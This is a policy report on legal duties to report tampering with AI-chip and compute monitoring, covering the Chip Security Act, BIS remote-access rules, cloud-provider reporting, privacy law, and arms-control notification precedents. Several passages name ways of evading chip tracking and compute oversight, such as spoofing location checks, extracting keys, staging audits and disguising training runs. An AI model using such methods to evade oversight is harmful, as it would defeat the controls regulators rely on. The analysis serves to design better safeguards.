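Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips and to impose a reporting duty on everyone with a licence or other authorisation to export them. Exporters would have to "promptly report" to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it was with a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to, including by trying to disable, spoof, mislead or circumvent the location check.

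This is nearly a model duty to report interference. It specifies who must report, and it covers failed attempts. It applies regardless of who did the tampering or why, and nobody has to show that harm followed. "Promptly" is vague, but Commerce could have set a specific deadline.

In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have attached the bill to that year's defence legislation. The draft kept the duty to report almost word for word, added "falsify" to the list of forbidden efforts, and gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. It also named audits and certifications as alternatives to location checks. Audits would therefore count as chip security mechanisms, so the tampering clause would cover a data centre manager who fills an empty rack with dummy servers before an audit as well as a hacker who spoofs a signal.

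The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The main changes to the reporting clause came that June. The 17 June version would have made Commerce write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location. The 28 June version made the reporting requirement optional. Under that text, Commerce must issue a final rule on chip security within a year, and the rule "may include a reporting requirement".

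The change from "shall" to "may" is the more obvious one, but the change of trigger matters about as much. Take two invented cases. In one, 200 chips in Kuala Lumpur stop answering the landmark server on a Monday and nobody knows why. The exporter has no credible information of anything, so under the May 2025 bill it could stay silent. Under a rule of the June kind it would have to report, once it had had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. (How many such reports would turn out to be false alarms is a separate problem.)

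In the other case, a former employee of the customer sends the exporter photographs of technicians trying to extract the chips' keys, but the location checks still come back normal. The May 2025 bill plainly required a report. The June text is ambiguous because it lists evidence of tampering among the "instances" in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, and here the mechanism has confirmed that. Commerce could read the clause broadly enough to cover the photographs, but a company's lawyer could just as easily read it to exclude them. Key extraction is the attack that most needs a report, because the location checks don't reveal it.

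The June text is also narrower geographically, covering only diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or one that the Secretary adds. The earlier versions would have required an exporter to report a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Thailand. The June text might not, even though much smuggling presumably begins with a detour through a third country.

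The June text also weakens the requirement to have a mechanism at all. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will make to Congress, so the department could reduce its own obligation by recommending little tracking.

### The defence bill of December 2026

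The Chip Security Act isn't law, but it is part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and negotiators then had to reconcile it with the Senate's. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips. Her sources expected the final text within days and described the changes to the three bills as minimal.

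The final wording of the reporting clause wasn't public as of 4 December. "Minimal changes" is weak evidence about it, because most people would call turning "may" back into "shall" a minimal change, yet that word determines whether Congress has created a duty or only permitted Commerce to create one. Eastland describes the bill as directing Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits both wordings.

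Even the stronger wording would take time to have any effect. If the President signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, Commerce would have to propose regulations by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. Exporters would not have to report anything under the Act until a rule came into force. The Secretary could also waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the Secretary found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

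Under the June text, any breach of the duty would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, for which civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a shipment of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is $60 million, compared with the $1 million maximum that California can impose on a developer.

### Who would have to report

The 2025 versions placed the duty on licence holders. This is simple, but the licence holder often won't have the evidence. Suppose a server manufacturer holds the export licence and Nvidia, which designed the chips, runs the location checks. Nvidia would see any failed checks but have no duty to report them, and the manufacturer, which has that duty, would gain nothing by asking about them. A freight company's warehouse staff may know more than either company, which is part of the case for paying whistleblowers who report chip smuggling.

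The June text leaves open who would have the duty to report. Commerce has to ask the public which categories of people the requirement should cover and how they should share information securely, so it could put the duty on whoever runs the mechanism. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, physically securing, distributing or exporting the chips. They would have to answer these demands, but this power wouldn't require them to report problems unprompted. Still, a company asked for a chip's current location couldn't honestly give the old address if it knew the chip's location check had failed.

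The Act doesn't apply to firms that only fabricate chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does for Nvidia. It also doesn't cover ordinary central processors, network switches, or chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

The largest exemption is for chips inside the United States, to which the June text does not let Commerce apply its requirements. This is natural for an export law, but it means that the Act could not require a report about interference with monitoring in an American data centre, where much of the world's frontier training takes place. It also leaves a gap in the Act's defences against smuggling, because a smuggler can buy chips from an American reseller, who needs no export licence for a domestic sale, and carry them abroad without telling anybody. Those chips would have a tracking mechanism only if the manufacturer had chosen to put one on every chip it sold.

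### Whether tracking works well enough to base a duty on

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. If the group were right, a duty to report failed checks would mostly produce reports about bad software. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and original cosponsor, disagreed. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

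Nvidia's own behaviour has since moved towards Foster's position. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This suggests that Nvidia considers the technology feasible, although it had reasons to promise a lot, because senators questioned its chief executive about export compliance that same week. The objection that tracking was *untested* remains reasonable, because software that locates cooperative customers may do much worse against someone who has spent months trying to defeat it.

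Huizenga's June text partly accommodates the industry's case. It bars Commerce from reading it as directing a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area), or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. Tracking would therefore depend on software, firmware and whatever protection for secret keys existing chips already have. The text also requires Commerce to estimate, within two years and then annually for three years, how much it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale. That estimate would be valuable to whoever decides what triggers a report, because a normal reading is poor evidence that nothing is wrong if defeating the check costs, say, $50 per chip.

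### The cloud provider as intermediary

Location tracking can't reveal who is using a chip. A data centre in Malaysia can keep every chip in its licensed rack, answer each ping in 3 milliseconds, and still rent the whole building to a company in Beijing. Only the compute provider is in a position to notice who the customer is.

Heim and colleagues, who examined what billing records reveal about training runs, also argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. A provider would secure its infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules, which could include reporting violations and cutting off a customer's access. Banks already play a similar role in preventing money laundering. The state can't monitor every transaction, so it requires the few institutions that handle most transactions to monitor their own.

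Requiring cloud providers to report to a central authority is attractive because only a limited number of them have enough chips in one place for training at the frontier. A regulator that had to find every developer of a large model would have to search through thousands of firms. Central reporting would also expose some evasion that no single provider could see. If a customer splits its work among four providers under four company names, each provider may find nothing odd about its quarter of the computation. An authority with all four reports could notice that the same person controls the companies.

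Relying on cloud providers to report interference has two weaknesses. First, a customer who wants to hide a training run will try to disguise it, for instance by padding its network traffic to resemble ordinary use of a finished model. The provider may notice that the pattern is strange but not know what it means. Second, several of the biggest developers own their data centres. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it is both provider and customer, so there is no intermediary to report interference.

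### The American proposals of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the provider would also have had to report it within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it.

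In September 2024 BIS proposed a second rule, this time requiring American companies to report quarterly on any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies with either would then have had to answer questions about their safety tests and the security of their model weights. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on numerical precision. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, so a company could have started and finished a reportable run between two quarterly reports.

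Both rules would have required reports of large-scale computing, but not of interference. A provider that discovered a customer had disguised its training would have had to report the training if it exceeded the reporting threshold, but not the disguise. Still, the rules would have given officials a baseline record of who had which clusters and who was renting them, making false entries easier to spot.

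The Commerce Department had not finalised either rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order on which most of their AI provisions were based. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in 2021, so they kept part of their legal basis, but the department seems not to have pursued the proposal.

### Remote access to chips abroad

The rule Commerce eventually issued controls access instead of requiring reports about it. It came into force on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters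 or a parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The 1,000 chips in this report's opening example would exceed it if they were H100s and a Chinese company rented them all.

The rule also applies after chips are sold. If a foreign data centre that bought its chips for local customers later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator played no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

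Exporters must vet a foreign data centre before selling it chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before proceeding. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and reads the rule as presuming that the exporter then knows of a violation. Data centres therefore have a strong reason to answer, since one that refuses may be unable to buy chips.

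The rule requires suppliers that use an exemption for American-headquartered customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. An exporter must also report if it relies on an exception for data centres that only run product recommendation systems for Chinese companies. Companies that have broken an older licensing requirement "should" disclose the violation voluntarily. None of these provisions requires a company to report a customer's interference with monitoring.

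A provider in Singapore might find that a customer has disabled its usage logger, and then work out that the customer is a front for a company in Shanghai. If the customer is above the threshold, the provider can't lawfully keep serving it without a licence. But the provider can cancel the contract, restore the logger and tell nobody. The customer can then move to another provider nearby, which will know nothing about what happened.

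The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a separate bill, never enacted, that would have given it authority over remote access. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills included with the Chip Security Act in the defence package, contains provisions on remote access by Chinese firms and might settle the question.

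### Whether any law requires a provider to report interference

No American law in force in early December 2026 appears to require a cloud provider to report a customer's interference with compute monitoring as such. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to report significant cybersecurity incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the provider or considerable damage to others, so the requirement may not cover a customer who quietly disables a usage monitor.

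The general American export regulations already impose one similar duty. Anyone who has made a statement to BIS, for example in a licence application, must correct it in writing immediately on receiving information that would show a reasonably prudent person that a material fact has changed. An exporter that learns its chips have left the licensed data centre arguably already has to tell BIS, whether or not the Chip Security Act becomes law.

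Until last month this would rarely have affected a cloud provider, since a provider that had never applied for a licence had no statement to correct. The remote-access rule changes that for providers with Chinese customers. A provider that applies for a licence by February will presumably have to describe its customers and how it checks on them. If a customer later deceives the provider during those checks, the description is no longer true, and the provider may have to tell BIS. BIS could remove the doubt by making a duty to report tampering a condition of each licence. Neither duty would cover a provider in Virginia that serves only American customers.

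### Privacy and the Constitution

A general duty would also have to cover that provider, which raises the strongest legal objections. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that offer computing services to the public may tell the government about their customers. They generally can't volunteer a customer's records, let alone the content of its files, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, protection of the provider's own property, or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A provider that merely suspects a customer of hiding a training run may therefore break the law by voluntarily telling BIS. This objection supports a mandatory duty, since a statute that required the report could also make it lawful.

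The constitutional objection is harder to remove. The Fourth Amendment protects people, and to some extent companies, against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has given the government broad power to obtain records held by a business. In 1974 it upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, and in 1976 it held that customers have no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank's records. A cloud provider's billing data seems similar to those records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location history, even though the phone company held it, because the data revealed so much about a person's life. Detailed hourly logs of what a company computes might reveal as much about its research.

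Providers can also object on their own behalf. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying. In January 2019 a federal judge relied on that decision to block a New York City law that would have required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month. A rule requiring cloud companies to submit records on all their large customers each quarter would be open to the same challenge.

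These cases bear much less on exporters. A company that applies for a licence has little basis for objecting to its conditions, and a ping reveals the location of a server rather than a person's movements. The cases also do little to protect foreign customers abroad. The Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreign citizen's property outside the United States, which is one reason why a rule limited to foreign customers, like the one proposed in January 2024, is easier to defend. Other countries' privacy laws may still be an obstacle. Huizenga's June text would require Commerce to clarify how its rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws.

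A narrow design could meet most of the objection. The provider would report only specific events, such as when a monitor stops transmitting without explanation, and would not send routine data about all customers. The report would describe the monitor, not the customer's work, and would identify the customer only by account number. The provider would preserve the customer's name, its logs and anything about its code, but the regulator would need a subpoena or a warrant to get them, and the provider could contest it. The provider would tell customers about the arrangement in advance, in their contracts.

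The law should also avoid making providers search their customers' workloads. When the state compels a private company to search, courts may treat the company as an agent of the state and apply the Fourth Amendment to its searches. One way to avoid this is to follow federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online companies to report such material when they learn of it but expressly doesn't require them to look for it. Most large companies look anyway, and courts have generally treated their searches as private.

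That model only partly suits cloud providers. A platform has commercial reasons to find abuse material, but a cloud provider may prefer not to know what its best customer is doing. A duty to keep a monitor running and check that it still works would mostly solve this problem, because a provider can fulfil it without reading the customer's data. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt that data so that even the provider can't read it. A provider could still fulfil this duty when the data is encrypted this way, but not a duty to inspect workloads.

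## States' duties to notify in arms control

No treaty in force obliges a state to tell another state when someone interferes with AI monitoring. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to adapt the duty from agreements on other dangerous technologies, mostly nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some notification duties in those agreements have lasted for decades between hostile governments, while others stopped working as soon as relations broke down.

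### Interference with missile warning systems

The closest precedent is Article 3 of an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each side must notify the other immediately if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

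The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another with improving the direct line between Washington and Moscow. The groups finished this work well before the two sides agreed on any limits to their weapons. In August 1971 President Nixon authorised the American delegation to conclude the agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT (National Security Council, *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War*, 1971).

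Article 3 sets a low standard of evidence. A government has to report signs of interference without first establishing who interfered, or even that anyone did. Under California's deception clause, by contrast, a developer must first conclude that its own model deceived it. In practice, the duty under Article 3 falls on the country whose radar or satellite is malfunctioning, because it sees the signs first, and it has to notify the country it is most likely to suspect.

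The condition about nuclear war narrows the duty considerably and makes it depend on the state of relations. Suppose a faulty transmitter on a fishing boat disrupts a radar in Alaska for ten minutes. When relations are calm, nobody would think of war, and the United States would not have to notify Moscow. During a crisis, the same ten minutes might well require a message. The government whose radar was disrupted decides whether the condition is met. This is only a limited loophole, because a government that fears an accidental war has its own reasons to send the message.

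Telling an enemy that your warning system is down can prevent a misunderstanding, even though it may seem foolish. Suppose Soviet warning satellites suddenly stop working. An American first strike might well begin this way, so the Soviet command puts its forces on alert. American satellites detect the alert, and American commanders, who don't know about the Soviet satellites, take it for preparations to attack. If Moscow tells Washington about the satellites, the Americans can understand the alert, deny responsibility and keep their own forces where they are.

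During SALT, American negotiators asked whether a government should plan to launch its missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from its warning systems, according to a memorandum by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1973).

If the Soviet Union reports that its satellites have been blinded, and the United States did not blind them, the United States learns that the Soviet Union can't see a launch coming. The two governments presumably accepted this risk because the duty to notify applies only when accidental war is the greater danger.

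The agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties. Neither government appears to have published any notice sent under the interference clause, so it is hard to say whether the clause has ever worked. The clause remains in force because the agreement has no expiry date.

### From the hotline to the risk reduction centres

Under the 1971 agreement, urgent messages go over the hotline, the direct link the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1987 they agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet (now Russian) defence ministry. The American staff translate incoming notices at once and pass them to the agencies that need them. They work around the clock and test the line every two hours, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023).

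The centres took over only some of the 1971 duties. Under the 1987 protocol, they carry the advance notices of missile launches that Article 4 of the 1971 agreement requires. Notices of interference aren't on the protocol's list, so the hotline remains the main channel for them, though either side may send other messages through the centres.

The United States used that freedom on 11 September 2001. It had put its forces on high alert after the attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centres saying that Russia was not the target of the alert.

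In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. When Russian warning systems detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered activating their "nuclear briefcases".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, although Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of a treaty that depended on the centres, and both acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war. In any case, a duty that names only "the government" as recipient is too vague, because a state could report a dead data-centre monitor to another country's foreign ministry without telling anyone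 who knows what the failure could mean.

### Special reports to nuclear inspectors

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Their agreements with the agency follow a model text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Paragraph 68 requires a state to make a special report if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The state must also make one if the containment, such as a wall or a sealed vessel, has unexpectedly changed so much that unauthorised removal of the material has become possible.

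A state must make a special report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "without delay". It must report an ordinary change in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred, so it can report a 1 March transfer as late as 30 April. Plant operators usually report to their national authority, which reports to the IAEA. The IAEA records delays and lists the significant ones in a yearly report.

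Paragraph 68 is mainly about nuclear material rather than the monitoring of it. If a lorry backs into a uranium store and leaves a hole big enough for a drum to pass through, the state must report the hole even if nobody has counted the drums yet. If the count then shows a loss above the limit, the state must report that too. But if a power cut switches off the agency's camera while the walls, drums and seals stay intact, the paragraph doesn't clearly require a report, because the containment hasn't changed. More detailed arrangements for a particular plant may fill that gap.

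The clause requiring notice when removal becomes possible may be the most useful wording for AI in any of these treaties. A provider that finds a monitoring device was unplugged for 58 hours can quickly establish that its chips could have done unrecorded work in that time, but it may need weeks to establish that they did.

The agency can check a special report by asking for clarification and carrying out a special inspection, whereas the recipient of a hotline message has to trust it or rely on its own intelligence. The agency must consult the state before inspecting and needs its agreement to visit additional places, although the agency's board can demand action in urgent cases. Even then, a state can refuse, as North Korea did when the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in February 1993. The next month, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

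### The ban on interfering with satellites

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side instead checked the other's compliance using its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Both texts forbid a party to interfere with the other's national technical means or to impede them by deliberate concealment, but neither requires anyone to report interference.

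The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise questions of "unintended interference" and volunteer information. A state whose satellite had worked abnormally could complain, but it was not required to, and a complaint might reveal how much the satellite could observe.

In 1975 American satellites detected intense infrared light from Soviet territory, and press reports later alleged that the Soviets were blinding the satellites with lasers. The US government concluded that the light came from large fires along broken gas pipelines and that it hadn't impaired US monitoring. The US could have asked the Soviets about the light without doing harm, but accusing them of interference would have been wrong.

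In 1972 it made some sense to ban interference without requiring states to report it, because the state affected owned the sensor. It would probably notice the problem and could decide for itself whether to complain. Compute monitoring is different if the device sits in a data hall on the territory of the inspected state. A foreign verifier may learn only that the readings have stopped, and the people who can find out why all work for or answer to the inspected state.

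The ABM Treaty banned interference with the other side's means of checking compliance, but the United States left the treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, contained a similar ban, which ended with the treaty in February 2026. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still contains one, but it protects only the means of checking that treaty's limit on underground nuclear tests.

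### Routine notices under START

The two START treaties required far more frequent notices than any of these agreements. Under New START, which came into force in 2011, the United States and Russia kept a shared database of their long-range missiles and bombers, each with its own identification number. Each party had to notify the other of most changes, such as moving a missile to a different base, within five days, and to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and compare what they found at a base with the database. A register of AI chips could work in much the same way.

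The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START by early 2023. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Russia sent 854 notifications in 2019 and the United States sent 1,514. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia sent 891 and the United States sent 1,182, so the invasion alone didn't stop the notifications.

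In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and stopped sending the notifications it required. Russia demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine as a condition of returning to the treaty. The United States kept sending notifications voluntarily until June, hoping that Russia would resume. Officials told TIME that Russia's total notifications would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

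A separate 1988 agreement remained in force after the suspension. It requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch, and both committed to continuing these notices after 2023. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the agreement as a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension.

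The duties to report missile launches and missile locations probably fared differently because of what each notice revealed. Satellites would detect a launch anyway, so announcing it reveals little, and it makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack. The location of every missile is more sensitive, and withholding it also let Russia put pressure on the United States without making an accidental war much more likely.

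### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government didn't tell its neighbours. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency announced the accident in a few sentences.

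Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months, and it came into force on 27 October 1986. If an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, the state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be physically affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and supply further information as it becomes available. The duty applies only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect the safety of people in another country. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

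The duty to notify did not clearly cover two later episodes in Russia. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced in nuclear reactors. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied having had an accident and sent no notification. It could also have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the concentrations elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone.

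The other episode began on 8 August 2019, when an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. Within two days, radiation stations at Dubna and Kirov had stopped sending data to the organisation in Vienna that monitors for nuclear tests, and two more Russian stations then stopped as well. The organisation said that the station operators had reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty that would make it compulsory isn't in force. Nobody outside Russia could establish whether someone had switched the stations off, and Russia had no duty to explain.

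| Rule | Who must notify | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement, Article 3 | United States or Russia | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with the systems, if there could be a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | The other party | Prevent accidental nuclear war |
| Special report, INFCIRC/153 | State under safeguards | Possible loss of nuclear material above a limit, or a change in containment that makes removal possible | Without delay | IAEA | Detect diversion to weapons |
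| 1972 treaties | Nobody; interference is forbidden | None | None | None; a joint commission hears complaints | Protect each side's satellites and sensors |
| New START (expired) | United States or Russia | Changes in missiles, bombers and bases | Within 5 days for most changes | The other party | Keep the shared database accurate |
| 1988 launch agreement | The party planning a launch | Any long-range ballistic missile launch | At least 24 hours before | The other party | Stop a test from looking like an attack |
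| 1986 convention | State responsible for the facility | An accident that may spread dangerous radiation across a border | Forthwith | IAEA and affected states | Let other countries protect their people |

### Iran's cameras

Iran is the best documented case of a state that removed the monitoring itself. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran let the IAEA put cameras in places that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement doesn't cover, such as the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings. That June, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and wrecked one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran then took down all four. When Iran showed the agency the remains in September, the wrecked camera's storage device was missing. Iran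 didn't allow replacement cameras until December.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board voted to criticise Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and that week Iran began a larger removal, of 27 cameras. It left in place about 40 that its safeguards agreement required. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would lose the ability to piece together what had happened after the cameras came down. Iran let the agency put some cameras back in 2023 but kept the recordings.

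Iran removed the cameras openly and told the agency about it. A duty to report interference would have added nothing, since the agency already knew who had removed the cameras and why. It still lacked the footage they would have recorded. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency has had no access to the workshops since February 2021 and so can't say how many centrifuges Iran has.

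### The report Iran has not made

The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites raised a more difficult question, because the agency needed information that only Iran had. Israel began the attacks on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. On the first day, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, but it doesn't know how much survived. The full stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

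Military attacks on seven Iranian sites with declared nuclear material were a clear case for a special report under Article 68 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which repeats the model text almost word for word. Five months later, in November 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that Iran owed the report "without delay" and had not yet made it. The delay was already longer than the month within which the agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium.

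Iran agreed to describe the damaged sites and their material "at the earliest possible time" in an agreement that Araghchi and Grossi signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025. On 20 November, the board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026, Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran Daily had already argued that the model agreement is based on peacetime conditions.

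The legal part of this argument is weak. Article 68 requires states to report unusual incidents, so such an incident can hardly suspend the duty. Another article allows for unusual circumstances that restrict inspectors' access, but it requires the state and the agency to make alternative arrangements promptly and doesn't excuse the state from reporting.

Iran's practical concern is more serious. In November 2025 the IAEA's board, which includes the United States, asked the agency to include the locations of Iran's uranium in its regular reports. The United States had bombed Iran in June and could have used an honest declaration to choose new targets. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. A legislature can promise a company that its report won't be used as evidence against it, but the IAEA can't offer a state similar protection against military use of its report.

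On 10 June 2026 the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that the board had been considering this step since June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance over the old uranium traces. The missing special report was therefore only part of the reason for the vote.

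The referral may change little. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, but Russia and China have condemned the new referral and can veto any new measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025, so the Council also had less left to threaten Iran with. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in mid-November 2026 the agency still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted material. The agency's inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility.

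### When states comply

Governments have given notice most reliably when failing to do so would have endangered them. Russia and the United States each want the other to know that a missile test is not an attack. In contrast, a prompt report on Chernobyl would have embarrassed the Soviet government, and one on the enriched uranium might have led to Iran losing its stockpile.

Detection by outsiders sometimes prompts a state to disclose an accident. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident within hours of Sweden's inquiry, when it had little left to gain from silence. But Russia still denied responsibility for the ruthenium in 2017, although stations in many countries had measured it, because air measurements abroad couldn't prove which building it came from. If outsiders detected signs that an AI monitor had failed, a state could likewise deny it unless inspectors could visit the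 data centre.

The thousands of START notices are weaker evidence of honesty than they look, because they mostly described lawful movements of weapons. Parties can exchange routine notices correctly while one of them hides a violation. For example, the INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The American centre was still receiving notifications under the treaty in 2019, the year the treaty collapsed.

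Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that governments in effect approve treaty notifications in advance, so staff can send one quickly without asking someone senior each time. Advance approval would matter even more for reports of interference, because an official who needs a minister's permission to send embarrassing news may wait a long time for it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need some convincing, since its government isn't used to routine communications that nobody at the top supervises, although it already exchanges launch notices with Russia. An AI treaty could reduce delays by having monitoring devices alert both sides automatically when the devices lose power or contact. The state would then have to explain a failure that the other side already knew about.

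## How a firm's duty differs from a state's

Companies own most AI chips, so a government that has promised to tell another government about interference will often have to hear about it from a company first. A statute or licence requires the company to report to its own government, and a treaty requires that government to notify others. Differences between the two duties affect how far anyone can rely on them.

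| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Who can punish a breach | Regulators and courts, under statute | Usually nobody; other parties can suspend the treaty or take countermeasures |
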